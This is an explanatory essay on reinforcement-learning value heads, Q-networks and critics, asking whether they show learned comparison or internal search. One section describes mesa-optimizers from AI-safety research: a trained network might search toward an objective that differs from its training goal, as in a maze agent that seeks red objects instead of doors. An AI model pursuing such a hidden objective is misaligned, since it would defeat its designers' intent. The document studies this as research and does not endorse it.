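# Why state-value heads and Q-value outputs do not show learned comparison

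## State values, action values and the question of internal search

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and collecting rewards. The agent might play a game, steer a robot or route network traffic. It receives a numerical reward after each step but is never told the right move, and an algorithm adjusts it to increase its total reward over time. In most current work the agent contains a neural network, which often estimates future reward. Some networks output one estimate for the whole situation, while others output one for each action the agent could take.

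State values and action values may or may not be a sign that the network weighs its options, roughly as a chess player weighs two moves. That depends on what exactly the values mean and how each part of the system uses them.

### Rewards, policies and values

A state is the situation the agent faces at one moment, an action is something it can do there, and a reward is the number it receives afterwards. The return is the total reward from some moment on. Most authors shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ (gamma), usually a little below 1, so that the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. A policy is the rule, often a network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) defines these terms in one paragraph, and the vocabulary has hardly changed since.

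Two quantities build on it. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent goes on acting by a given policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following that policy. "Expected" here means averaged over the luck of the environment and over any randomness in the policy. The definitions differ only in the first step: V leaves it to the policy, and Q fixes it. It follows that V(s) is the average of the action values in s, each weighted by the probability that the policy gives to that action. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states this identity next to the definition of a third quantity, the advantage:

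A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The advantage is the gain or loss from taking action a now instead of letting the policy pick.

Suppose a drone with a half-empty battery can fly on, hover or go back to recharge. The action values are 10 for flying on, 6 for hovering and 2 for recharging, and the policy picks them with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The state value is then V = 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 7. The advantages are +3, −1 and −5, and their weighted average is zero, as it always is under the policy for which the values were computed. Action values of 4, 10 and 10 would also give a state value of 7. If the drone always flew on from this state and never came back to it, the state value would rise to 10 without any change in the three action values.

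So going from Q to V loses information. Murphy says it is unclear how to get a policy from a state-value function alone, at least when the agent has no model of where each action leads, and introduces the Q function to solve this problem.

### Heads, logits, softmax and argmax

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of numbers called activations. Training adjusts the weights that connect one layer to the next. One run from input to output is a forward pass. Many agents have a shared body, called the trunk, and one or more heads, which are small parts that each turn the trunk's activations into one kind of output.

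Heads can be very small. *Autonomous Adaptive Solver Selection for Chemistry Integration via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent with two actions whose trunk has two layers of 128 neurons. The policy head is a matrix with one row of 128 weights per action, so it produces two numbers. The value head is a single row of 128 weights, so the state value is one weighted sum of the trunk's activations, and the head cannot compare alternatives. If this network compares its two actions before producing the final scores, it does so in the trunk.

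A policy head outputs raw scores called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For the drone, logits of 0.69, 0 and 0 give almost exactly the policy above, since e^0.69 is about 2 and the probabilities are then about 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4. Logits of 100.69, 100 and 100 give the same policy. Only the differences between logits affect the softmax's output, so a logit is not an estimate of reward.

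Argmax is cruder than softmax because it returns the highest-scoring option and discards the size of the gap. In Murphy's example, a softmax over the estimated rewards of two actions picks the better one 88% of the time when the estimates are 4 and 6, but only 55% of the time when they are 4.9 and 5.1. A rule that takes the argmax but acts at random one time in ten picks the better action 95% of the time in both cases.

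Softmax and argmax have no trained weights. They work the same way on the outputs of a trained agent as on those of a network with random weights, which is why it matters so much where the designers put them.

### Three places where an operation can sit

The significance of a "max" in an agent's source code depends on which part of the system runs it. It can be part of the network's forward pass, the program that calls the network and acts on its output, or the training algorithm, which adjusts the weights and stops running when training ends.

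The code that Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives for an Atari-playing agent shows the split well, because each part has its own function:

- The forward function runs four stacked game frames through three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and returns a list of action values. It does nothing else.
- The action-selection function first draws a random number. With a small probability it returns a random action and does not run the network at all. Otherwise it runs the network and applies argmax to the list.
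- The update function, which only training uses, takes the maximum over the action values of the *next* state and builds from it the target toward which training pushes the network's estimate.

The calling program and the training algorithm both compare the action values, but the programmer wrote no such comparison into the forward pass. The trained weights might still contain one. Reading the source code cannot settle this, because the code fixes only the shape of the layers, and training sets the weights.

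The boundary between the forward pass and the calling program is partly a matter of taste. Mnih and colleagues count the softmax as the network's output layer, while Bista's drone controller applies a softmax in a separate sampling function, after calling the forward pass. The controller's softmax splits bandwidth among three groups of users so that the shares sum to one; it does not select an action. Moving a softmax between the forward pass and the calling program changes neither the behaviour nor the weights. The question of learned comparison depends on whether training shaped the operation or a designer put it there.

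### Two standard designs

An actor-critic agent has a policy head, the actor, and a value head, the critic. In the version that Mnih and colleagues typically use, the network has one softmax output for the policy and one linear output for the state value, and the two share every other layer. The critic's estimate is used in training, where the algorithm subtracts V(s) from the return the agent then collected to estimate the advantage. If the drone flies on and collects 10 where the critic predicted 7, the difference is +3 and the update makes flying on more likely in that state. The value head passes nothing to the policy head when the agent acts, so removing it from a trained agent of this kind would not change how the agent flies. *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (2026) puts the same two heads on a transformer, the type of network behind today's language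 models. There the designers' code also masks the logits of invalid actions, samples from the softmax during training and may switch to the most probable action for evaluation. The two heads commonly share layers, but Murphy cites recent work arguing that separate networks can do better because the actor and critic need to extract different features from the input.

A Q-network has no policy head. It outputs one value per action, and the calling program takes the argmax. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), compares this layout with one that takes the action as part of the input. That alternative needs a separate forward pass for each action, so its computation grows linearly with the number of actions, whereas a network with one output per action produces all the values in a single pass. DQN used this layout to save computation,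 not to make the network deliberate. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) still starts from a network that maps a state to a vector of action values. Murphy calls the resulting rule of behaviour the "implicit policy", which fits because the policy exists only once argmax is applied to the vector.

The action values can also be accurate but tied, so argmax cannot rank them. Murphy's example is a line of cells with a reward of 1 at one end. Without discounting, both directions from the middle cell are worth 1, because the agent can turn round and reach the goal later. With γ = 0.9, the step toward the goal is worth more. The designer's choice of γ produces this ranking before any network is involved.

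### Why anyone asks whether comparison is learned

The question of internal search comes mostly from AI safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what training optimizes a system to do from what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans, policies or the like for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents.

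On this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs internally, not on its input-output behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which very reliably keeps water in the bottle but runs no search over ways to do so, because the human who designed it did that search earlier. They say much the same of image classifiers, whose error falls during training but which do not, in general, optimize anything themselves.

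Training might, however, produce a network that predicts the outcomes of several plans and picks the plan whose outcome scores best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and warn that powerful search could arise where no programmer intended it, and that the objective guiding the search could differ from the one used in training. Suppose an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training. The two objectives lead to different behavior only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. There, an agent that learned to reach red things may skillfully find its way to the red objects instead of the doors.

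The usual explanation for why training might produce search, given in the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), is that a model that must answer well on a wide variety of inputs may do better to search for a good answer each time than to memorize one for every situation. For Q-networks specifically, Hubinger and colleagues point to TreeQN, an agent whose designers built a tree search into the computation of its action values. They suggest that an ordinary DQN with a sufficiently expressive network might learn something similar without being designed to. The form of the output would not show whether a network searches, because both agents would output one number per action, as would a network that does no search.

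In 2025 it was still unclear how far any of this describes real agents. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) called it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal, but presented a small network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban as an example of one that does.

Learned comparison requires less than a full mesa-optimizer. A network could compare two moves without a general search procedure or an objective that one could locate and read off. But a system that looks for high-scoring options has to compare scores with each other, or at least with a threshold, so comparison is a sensible first thing to look for. Neither finding it nor failing to find it would show whether a network is dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that their real worry is a system that pushes toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and that search may be neither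 necessary nor sufficient for that.

Neither a state value nor a list of action values is enough alone to show that a network learned to compare options. A state value is one number for one state under one policy, so it includes no alternatives to compare. A list of action values does cover alternatives, but it only leads to a choice through an argmax, a softmax or some other part that the designers built in. These outputs can still look like evidence of an optimizer, because an optimizer is defined in terms of options and an objective that scores them. A value head seems to supply the objective, and a Q-network's output looks like a list of options that have already been scored.

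## What it takes to compare options, and to have learned to

A system can have a number for every option and still not compare them. In the sense that matters for value heads and Q-networks, comparison has five parts:

1. Separate signals in the system stand for at least two options.
2. Each option has a score.
3. The scores share a common scale, so that a higher number means a better option no matter which option it belongs to.
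4. Some operation depends on the relation between the scores, such as which one is larger or by how much.
5. The result of that operation affects what the system does.

The drone with action values of 10, 6 and 2 for flying on, hovering and recharging meets all five conditions once a program applies argmax to the list and acts on the result. If the program instead made the drone fly on whenever the first value exceeded 8, the drone would do the same thing in this state, but the fourth condition would not be met because the program would ignore the other two values.

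A score need not measure overall worth. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that brains often choose without computing a general-purpose value for each option. A person hunting for an apartment may simply take the cheapest, or may compare price, area and neighbourhood one at a time and take the one that wins on the most criteria. This is still comparison, because the rents are scores on a common scale. A rule such as "when thirsty, take the orange and leave the car" is different because it gives neither item a score. Such rules can favour A over B, B over C and C over A, which no assignment of scores can reproduce.

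It can be hard to tell whether a signal is a score or the outcome of a comparison. Hayden and Niv describe recordings in which neurons responded weakly to option B when it came with a better option A, and strongly to B when it came with a worse option C. The neurons may only have been adjusting their limited range of firing rates. But if the signal is relative, some comparison has already happened upstream of it. The drone's advantage of −1 for hovering is relative in this sense, because it is negative only because flying on is worth more.

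### Evaluation, ranking, selection and search

Evaluation means giving one thing a score, as a value head does for a state. In the brain, it seems to be partly separate from comparison. According to *Dissociable components of the reward circuit are involved in appraisal versus choice*, one group of brain regions was more active when participants compared options to make a choice than when they appraised the whole set. Activity in another group tracked how much participants liked the options in both tasks.

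A ranking is an order that an observer can read off. If three thermometers on a wall show 18, 21 and 25 degrees, anyone can put the readings in order, but nothing in the thermometers does. A list of action values is a ranking in this sense before argmax runs.

Selection means that one option gets chosen by any process, including the roll of a die. Even reliably good selection may need very little comparison, as work on starlings suggests. *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* describes experiments in which the best predictor of how often a bird preferred one food source to another was how quickly it responded to each source when it met them separately. In the resulting model, each option triggers its own response after its own delay, and the bird takes the option whose response comes first. Suppose the delay is equally likely to be 2 or 4 seconds for one source, and 3 or 5 seconds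 for the other. The first source then wins three times in four, and the average wait is 2.75 seconds with both present, compared with 3 seconds for the better source alone. The model therefore predicts that choices are faster than responses to a single source, whereas deliberation at the moment of choice ought to make them slower.

The race does meet part four, since the outcome depends on which delay is shorter. But the race has a single winner because a bird can peck only one option at a time, much as argmax settles a Q-network's choice. In *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, the birds accepted an option faster if it had ranked well among the options they had met in the same setting, so the delays already reflected past comparisons.

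In a search, the system also generates the options. *Searching for Searching for Search* (Hudson, 2024) lists generating, evaluating, comparing and selecting as separate steps that search algorithms combine in different ways, along with others such as merging and splitting sets of options. Hudson's "comparing" is looser than the five parts above because it includes rankings without explicit scores. A chess program that tries out sequences of moves and replies has to generate those sequences, while the drone doesn't need to generate options because its three actions are fixed.

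### The untrained-network test

A system may compare options because a designer built that in or because training produced it. Researchers can tell which by replacing the trained weights with random ones, keeping the architecture and the surrounding program the same, and checking whether the system still compares options. Any comparison that remains did not come from training.

A Q-network with random weights might output 0.03, −0.11 and 0.08 for the drone's three actions, and argmax would then send the drone back to recharge. The choice is worthless, but the program still picks the highest output, as it does in every state and with any weights. The observation "this agent picks its highest-valued action" therefore has probability 1 whether or not the network learned to compare, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the odds that the network did. Training makes the outputs track future reward,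 but this shows only that the network learned to score actions.

An observation that survives randomizing the weights is not evidence of learned comparison, but disappearing under randomization is not enough to make it evidence. Good play disappears with random weights, for example, but so does a memorized table of good moves.

Intuition is a poor guide to what random networks lack. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features simple enough to describe in words. They applied them to language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random weights. The copies predicted text very poorly. Yet in many settings, especially in the larger models, automatic scores for how well the descriptions fitted the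 features were about as high for the copies as for the originals. The two did differ in how many kinds of token the features of later layers responded to, with a wider variety in trained models and only one or a few in random ones. Heap and colleagues recommend using randomized baselines routinely. The choice of random network also matters, since copies with the same mean and variance as the trained weights resembled the trained models more closely than the models' own starting weights did.

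Random layers can even take part in useful computation. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the inner layers of small transformers at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings, which convert input tokens into activations and final activations into output tokens. With 1,024 activations per position, these networks reached 100% accuracy on ten-digit addition, modular arithmetic and looking up an earlier item in a sequence. With 16 activations, they reached 1.3% on modular arithmetic. A wide random network seems to contain so many computations that training only has to find an encoding that brings out the right one. Comparison that arose this way would still count as learned, because it would disappear with random embeddings, but checking which inner weights had changed during training would not reveal it. The test therefore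 has to randomize the whole network, including the embeddings.

The inputs have to stay the same too. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that suitable prompts can make a transformer with entirely random weights compute a kernel estimator, which is a weighted average of known examples. A prompt built for one particular set of random weights can supply the computation from outside the network.

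### Hard cases

An agent that looks up the best action for each state in a table compares nothing when it acts. The drone's entry is "fly on", with no information about hovering or recharging. A person or algorithm may have compared the actions when filling in the table, but that happened before the agent acted, like the design of Hubinger and colleagues' bottle cap. An agent that applies argmax to a table of action values does compare options, though the comparison is imposed. The two tables can produce identical behaviour in every state, so watching the drone fly would not show which one it uses.

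An ordinary thermostat subtracts the room's temperature from a target and turns on the heating if the room is too cold. The two numbers are a measurement and a target, and neither is a score for an option. Hudson notes that one could redescribe a thermostat as searching over the options "up" and "down". That would be accurate for a more complex thermostat that predicts the result of each option. If the room is at 18 degrees and the target is 20, it might predict 20.5 degrees in ten minutes with the heating on and 17 with it off. It would then compute the distances from the target, 0.5 and 3, and pick the option with the smaller distance. This thermostat compares options, but it did not learn to do so, because an engineer built the comparison in.

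A single unit that computes max(0, x − y) outputs zero unless x is larger than y. Such a unit is easy to build, because a standard "rectified" unit adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero, so weights of +1 and −1 give exactly this formula. Adding y to the output gives the larger of x and y. Whether the unit compares options depends on what x and y stand for. It detects an edge if they are the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, but it compares options if they are the values of flying on and hovering and the result reaches the policy.

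The weights matter as well, because they set how much each score counts relative to the other. With x = 6 and y = 10, a unit that computes max(0, 2x − y) outputs 2, as if x were the better option. Opposite signs on two inputs are not evidence of learned comparison, since half of all two-input units in a typical random network have them. Neuroscientists who look for a similar subtraction in the brain face the same kind of problem. *Correlates of decisional dynamics in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex* reports that neurons that fired more for a higher first offer tended to fire less for a higher second one (a correlation of −0.30). That pattern effectively subtracts one value from the other, and the sign of the difference gives the decision. It is evidence of comparison only because the experimenters had reason to think that the two signals were values of offers.

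Max pooling is a layer that passes on the largest of several numbers and drops the rest. In an image classifier, the numbers usually measure how strongly some pattern appears at neighbouring places, not the value of options. *Value Iteration Networks* (2016), however, gives a layer one channel per action, with each channel corresponding to that action's values across a map. Max pooling across the channels computes V(i,j) = maxₐ Q(a,i,j) for every cell (i,j), and the network repeats this K times to plan further ahead. The network therefore compares options inside the forward pass, but its design imposes this comparison. Training supplies the contents of the channels, and the layer takes the maximum across them whatever the weights are.

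Attention, the central operation of transformers, is harder to classify. An attention head gives each item in the input a score, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and outputs a weighted average of information from the items. Raising one score lowers every other item's weight, so each weight depends on that item's score relative to the others, even in an untrained network. But the designers did not decide what the scores measure or what the items represent.

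In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%, and in all of them the attention head gave more weight to larger numbers and copied whatever it attended to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplied its weight relative to the others by about 3.44. Given 50 and three 49s, such a head puts 3.44/(3.44 + 3) ≈ 0.53 of its weight on the 50, which is just enough for the model to output 50 if the head copies all numbers equally strongly. With a fourth 49, the 49s would together outweigh the 50, but these models were never given more than four numbers.

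Here a built-in softmax does the comparing, but the network has learned in training to give it scores that make it compare sizes. If the items stood for candidate moves and the scores for their expected returns, such a head would be much closer to learned comparison than a Q-network's argmax is, because training, rather than a designer, would have put the softmax to that use.

The fourth 49 is one case of a general weakness. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the scores stay within a fixed range, every item's weight shrinks toward zero as the number of items n grows. At the usual temperature of 1, no weight can exceed e^δ/n, where δ is the gap between the highest and lowest score. In the language model Gemma 2B, δ averaged 5.69 across attention heads on an input of about 4,000 tokens, so a head with that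 gap can put at most about 7% of its weight on any one token.

A network can compare options correctly and still choose badly. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained a network to pick the highest-priority item from sets of at most 16. Ordinary attention scores each item on its own, but this network compares each item with its rivals inside the layer and counts how many outrank it. On sets of 4,096 items, it chose correctly only 42% of the time with a soft count and at least 99.96% of the time with a hard count. The weights were the same in both cases, so the errors came from the soft count and not from the comparisons.

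The remaining case is a policy that comes only from reinforcing successful actions. The classic algorithm, REINFORCE, lets the agent act, takes the return Rₜ that followed each action, and moves the weights in the direction

Σₜ Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

where π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. With positive returns, each update pushes up the probability of the actions taken, and it pushes hardest where the return was largest. There is no value head and no list of action values. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, object to calling such methods value-free, because Rₜ is itself an estimate of the action value, taken from a single try. But the algorithm uses that estimate only for learning and does not keep it from one episode to the next, so none is left when the finished policy acts. They also argue that the agent is the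 whole algorithm and not just the policy network. On that view the agent does use values, though this says nothing about what the trained network does on its own.

The policy retains only a set of tendencies. Hayden and Niv imagine four actions that lead to 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Training may end with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. This policy is optimal, yet it gives the fourth action, which is as good as the third, the same weight as the worst, and nobody could work out the number of drops from these weights. An operation that picks the largest weight does relate four numbers to each other, but they are not estimates of worth, and the designers supplied the operation. The final weights do not show whether anything in the trunk compared the actions.

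Stored tendencies can lead to characteristic mistakes. In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues that Hayden and Niv discuss, people learned which of two options was more rewarding and, separately, which of two others was less punishing. When they later had to choose between the less rewarding option and the less punishing one, they tended to choose the less punishing one, which had been the better option in its original pair, while the other had been the worse option in its pair. A fresh comparison of expected payoffs would have favored the less rewarding option.

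### The dispute over the word "search"

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires an internal search, but people disagree about what counts as search. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, uses the word narrowly, for a process that evaluates multiple candidates and returns the best one. A process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. The pathfinding algorithm A* is a central example, and a thermostat is a central counter-example. Vendrov expects training to produce little search in this sense, because a forward pass has a fixed budget of computation, and evaluating each candidate uses computation that could have gone into a better direct policy. Randomized mazes might be an exception, since they offer few shortcuts.

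In the comments under the essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth defends a broader definition, in which a general search process takes in an objective from a wide class and returns a plan that scores well on it. He considers listing actions and evaluating their consequences a wildly inefficient way to do that, and says people spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies instead. Another commenter objected that this definition would cover lookup tables, and the reply was that it excludes methods that work on only a few problems. Gauss-Jordan elimination, the textbook procedure for solving systems of linear equations, computes the answer directly without trying any candidates. Vendrov thinks the broader definition would have to include it, but finds it strange to call it a search.

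Vendrov's narrow notion matches what Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, calls selection, which requires more than outputting one option. A selection process can produce any of its options and get feedback on how good each one is, and only the final output counts. A control process gets a single path, as with a heat-seeking missile, which has to steer by its sensors and cannot fly ten routes and keep the best. A chess program is both, since it plays each real game once but considers many moves before making each one. Demski describes the two as clusters of examples without a formal boundary, and suggests that they may be two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system. The essay also questions Hubinger and colleagues' decision to leave control out of their definition, since a controller might push hard toward a bad outcome without doing any internal search.

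Broad definitions make search harder to find. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) points out that people often search over constraints, as when a chess player looks for threats that any good plan must deal with. If a network searched this way, its internal signals might not represent moves. Hudson tried to write a definition that covers every reasonable case and concluded that it was useless for recognizing search in a network.

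The argument that value outputs do not show learned comparison is stronger under some definitions of search than others. It holds fully under the narrow definition, because a network that compares nothing cannot search in that sense. A Q-network and its argmax together evaluate a few candidates and return the best, so the pair performs a very small search, but the trained part only supplies the scores.

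Under Wentworth's definition of search, a network might search by computing a good plan directly, as Gauss-Jordan elimination computes a solution, without comparing two scores. A lack of learned comparison would then not show a lack of search. The value outputs still would not be evidence of search, because a standard Q-network takes only a state as input, and its one objective is implicit in its weights.

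If "search" is defined broadly enough to include a thermostat that "chooses" between up and down, then every policy searches, including that of a Q-network with random weights. Under that definition, knowing that a network searches doesn't help us learn what training produced.

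## Why a state value evaluates no alternatives

The argument that a value head gives no sign of comparison is short:

1. In each state, the value head outputs a single number.
2. The number estimates the return from the present state.
3. No part of the number belongs to any particular action.
4. The number therefore cannot show which action is better.

Suppose an agent can go left or right, and then the episode ends. In state A, going left is worth 0.7 and going right 0.1. In state B, left is worth 0.3 and right 0.7. The state value under the best possible policy, written V*, is 0.7 in both states, but the best action is left in A and right in B. A rule that received only the state value would have to treat the two states alike. Always going left would lose 0.4 in B, always going right would lose 0.6 in A, and tossing a coin would lose an average of 0.3 in A and 0.2 in B.

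Most critics don't estimate V* anyway. They estimate the value of the policy that the agent currently follows. That value is a weighted average of the action values, whereas V* is their maximum. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to reinforcement learning, gives the formula:

V*(s) = maxₐ Q*(s,a)

Here Q* is the action value if the agent acts optimally afterwards. In the example, a policy that chooses by coin toss has a value of 0.4 in A and 0.5 in B. A policy that always goes right has a value of 0.1 in A, so an accurate critic for it outputs 0.1 there, although the agent could have had 0.7. An action that the policy never takes in a state adds nothing to the average there, however good it is.

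Critics for language models can output many numbers at once without breaking the first premise, because the numbers are values for successive stages of one answer. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes a critic that gives a value for every position in a text in a single forward pass. The value at the fortieth word estimates how the answer is going after forty words, and no value in the list is for a different fortieth word. A program could run the critic on several continuations, just as a chess program can value the position after each legal move, but then the program supplies the alternatives.

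### What a critic is for

Designers add critics mainly to make training less noisy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard actor-critic algorithm, works like this when it trains a language model to solve maths problems. The state is the problem plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so without discounting the state value is simply the probability that the model will finish correctly. One round of training has five steps:

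1. The policy writes answers to a batch of problems, and a checker marks them.
2. The critic reads each answer and outputs a value for every position.
3. The algorithm estimates the advantage of each token. In the simplest version, it takes the final reward and subtracts the critic's value from just before that token.
4. The algorithm makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely, within limits on how far the policy may move in one round.
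5. The algorithm adjusts the critic so that its outputs move toward the rewards that the answers actually earned.

Results far from the critic's value change the policy the most. If the value is 0.9, a failure gives an advantage of −0.9 and a success only +0.1. If the value is 0.1, a failure gives −0.1 and a success +0.9.

The number that the algorithm subtracts is a baseline. According to the online textbook chapter *Baselines and Variance Reduction*, a baseline may depend on the state but not on the action, and subtracting it does not change the expected update. The reason is visible in the algebra. A baseline b(s) contributes, on average,

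Σₐ π(a|s) b(s) ∇ log π(a|s) = b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇ 1 = 0

because the probabilities of all actions always sum to one. The first step moves b(s) outside the sum, which works only if b(s) is the same for every action. So the state value suits this job precisely because it does not distinguish between actions.

The subtraction compares what happened with what usually happens from that point, but the training code performs it, and only during training. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) observes that most researchers and engineers deploy only the policy after PPO training, and that others cannot use the value model because its trainers did not save or release it. The paper proposes keeping the value model to guide a tree search over possible continuations. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) similarly uses a value model to score unfinished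 solutions as a language model writes them. In both cases, a procedure outside the value model produces the continuations.

Researchers can also train strong policies without any critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same problem, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, and every token gets an advantage of about +1.73 in the correct answers and about −0.58 in the wrong ones. *OPPO* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) calls GRPO the most widely adopted algorithm of its kind. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for working out which steps deserve credit for a result, notes that DeepSeek-R1 learned its long chains of reasoning through GRPO.

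GRPO comes closer to comparing alternatives than a critic does, because it scores several answers to the same problem relative to each other. As with a critic, though, the training code makes the comparison. A model trained with GRPO may still have learned to compare options internally, so the absence of a value head is no more informative about learned comparison than its presence.

### How well critics rank alternative steps

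An outside program could rank alternatives by running a critic on each one, even though the critic itself outputs no choice. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) tested how well ordinary PPO critics do this. They trained two language models, DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B, on competition problems from MATH and easier grade-school problems from GSM8K. They compared standard PPO with their own variant, VinePPO, which has no value network. To value an unfinished solution, VinePPO has the policy complete it nine times and takes the share of correct completions. The rest of the algorithm is the same, so any difference in results comes from the value estimates.

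For the ranking test, the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point in a solution. They estimated the true value of each step from 256 completions, with a standard error of at most about 0.03, then checked whether the critic gave the best step its highest value. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. With DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, PPO's critic stayed near chance for most of training and improved only slightly. VinePPO's estimates from nine completions identified the best step with high accuracy throughout, so the steps differed enough to be ranked.

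These critics scored well on the usual measure, though. Their explained variance, the share of the variation in true values that the predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9. The two results are compatible because a critic can score well by recognizing which problems are hard. Suppose five next steps in an easy problem have true values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, while five in a hard problem have values of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A critic that outputs 0.8 for every step of the easy problem and 0.2 for every step of the hard one explains 82% of the variance, but it cannot rank any two steps within a problem.

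Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that the critic's errors grew as a solution went on. They suspect the critic memorized the early steps, which resemble the training data, and generalized poorly to the more varied later ones.

A policy can improve a lot even when its critic does no better than chance at tracking whether an answer is getting better or worse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, estimated true values at nine points along each answer, using 128 completions per point, and checked whether a PPO critic's value moved in the same direction from one point to the next. The critic's accuracy fell from 50.34% to 45.91% (chance is 50%) during training. Yet PPO raised the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base on maths benchmarks from 23.1% to 37.5%.

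When the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's value, the value serves as a baseline, so a bad critic makes the updates noisier but does not bias them. The reward still depends on which answers were correct, so the policy can learn from it. A policy that chooses well is therefore not evidence that its critic can tell good steps from bad ones.

### What better critics have changed

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built a critic that writes out its reasoning about an unfinished solution before scoring it from 0 to 10. They compared it with a standard critic, which produces its score in one forward pass. To test ranking, they generated several candidate segments for each problem, had a critic score each one, and counted how often the best candidate got the highest score.

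| Candidates | Guessing | Standard critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Shan and colleagues say the standard critic falls quickly toward chance as the number of candidates grows. That seems a little harsh, since with eight candidates it still found the best one about 1.6 times as often as guessing. It also did better than the critics Kazemnejad and colleagues tested, although the models and candidates were different. So the finding that critics rank next steps no better than chance doesn't hold for all critics.

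Wang and colleagues changed the standard critic in another way. Their version adds up a contribution from each token to get the log-odds of success, instead of predicting the value at each position afresh. When they held the policy fixed, this critic got the direction of change right 52.71% of the time, compared with 50.70% for a standard critic with the same loss function. Both figures are close to a coin toss. Even so, training with the new critic beat ordinary PPO by 7.0 points on a 4-billion-parameter model and by 8.4 points on an 8-billion-parameter one. (The gap in accuracy between the critics was larger later in training, at roughly 4 to 7 points.)

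*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, training critics for models with up to 397 billion parameters. At that size, average benchmark accuracy was 87.3% with a critic and 85.1% with a modern version of GRPO. The critic helped more when a 35-billion-parameter model wrote only one answer per problem, which leaves no group to average over. Average accuracy then peaked at 80.9% with the critic, while two methods without one peaked at 70.4% and 67.4% before getting worse.

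Shen and colleagues also use the critic to decide which problems the model practises on. A program converts the critic's value for an unanswered problem into an estimated chance of success and combines it with any past results. The program is most likely to accept the problem if the chance is near 50%. It accepts or rejects each problem separately, so even this selection involves no comparison of options.

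Recent critics are better training tools, and some rank candidates noticeably better than chance. Even with a perfect critic, which would score 100% in every row of the table above, someone would still have to generate the candidates, run the critic on each one and pick the highest-scoring candidate. In the ranking test, the researchers' code does all three.

### Could the maximum be inside the network?

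A serious objection is that V*(s) is by definition the largest of the action values, so the correct output depends on all the alternatives. In state A, the output should be 0.7, but if going right were worth 0.8, it should be 0.8. A network that gets V* right across many varied states might therefore have learned to score each action and take the maximum. This would take very few components, such as the rectified unit described earlier, which computes max(0, x − y). The objection also applies to the critic of a very strong agent, even if it was not trained to output V*. A policy's state value approaches V* as the policy improves, so the critic has to learn nearly the same function.

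In some environments, it is hard to see how a network could avoid such work. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs environments from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of logical conditions. Their rules are very simple, but computing the optimal value, V*, is NP-complete. A network that output V* correctly for every such puzzle would have to solve 3-SAT, which a simple list of learned patterns is unlikely to do.

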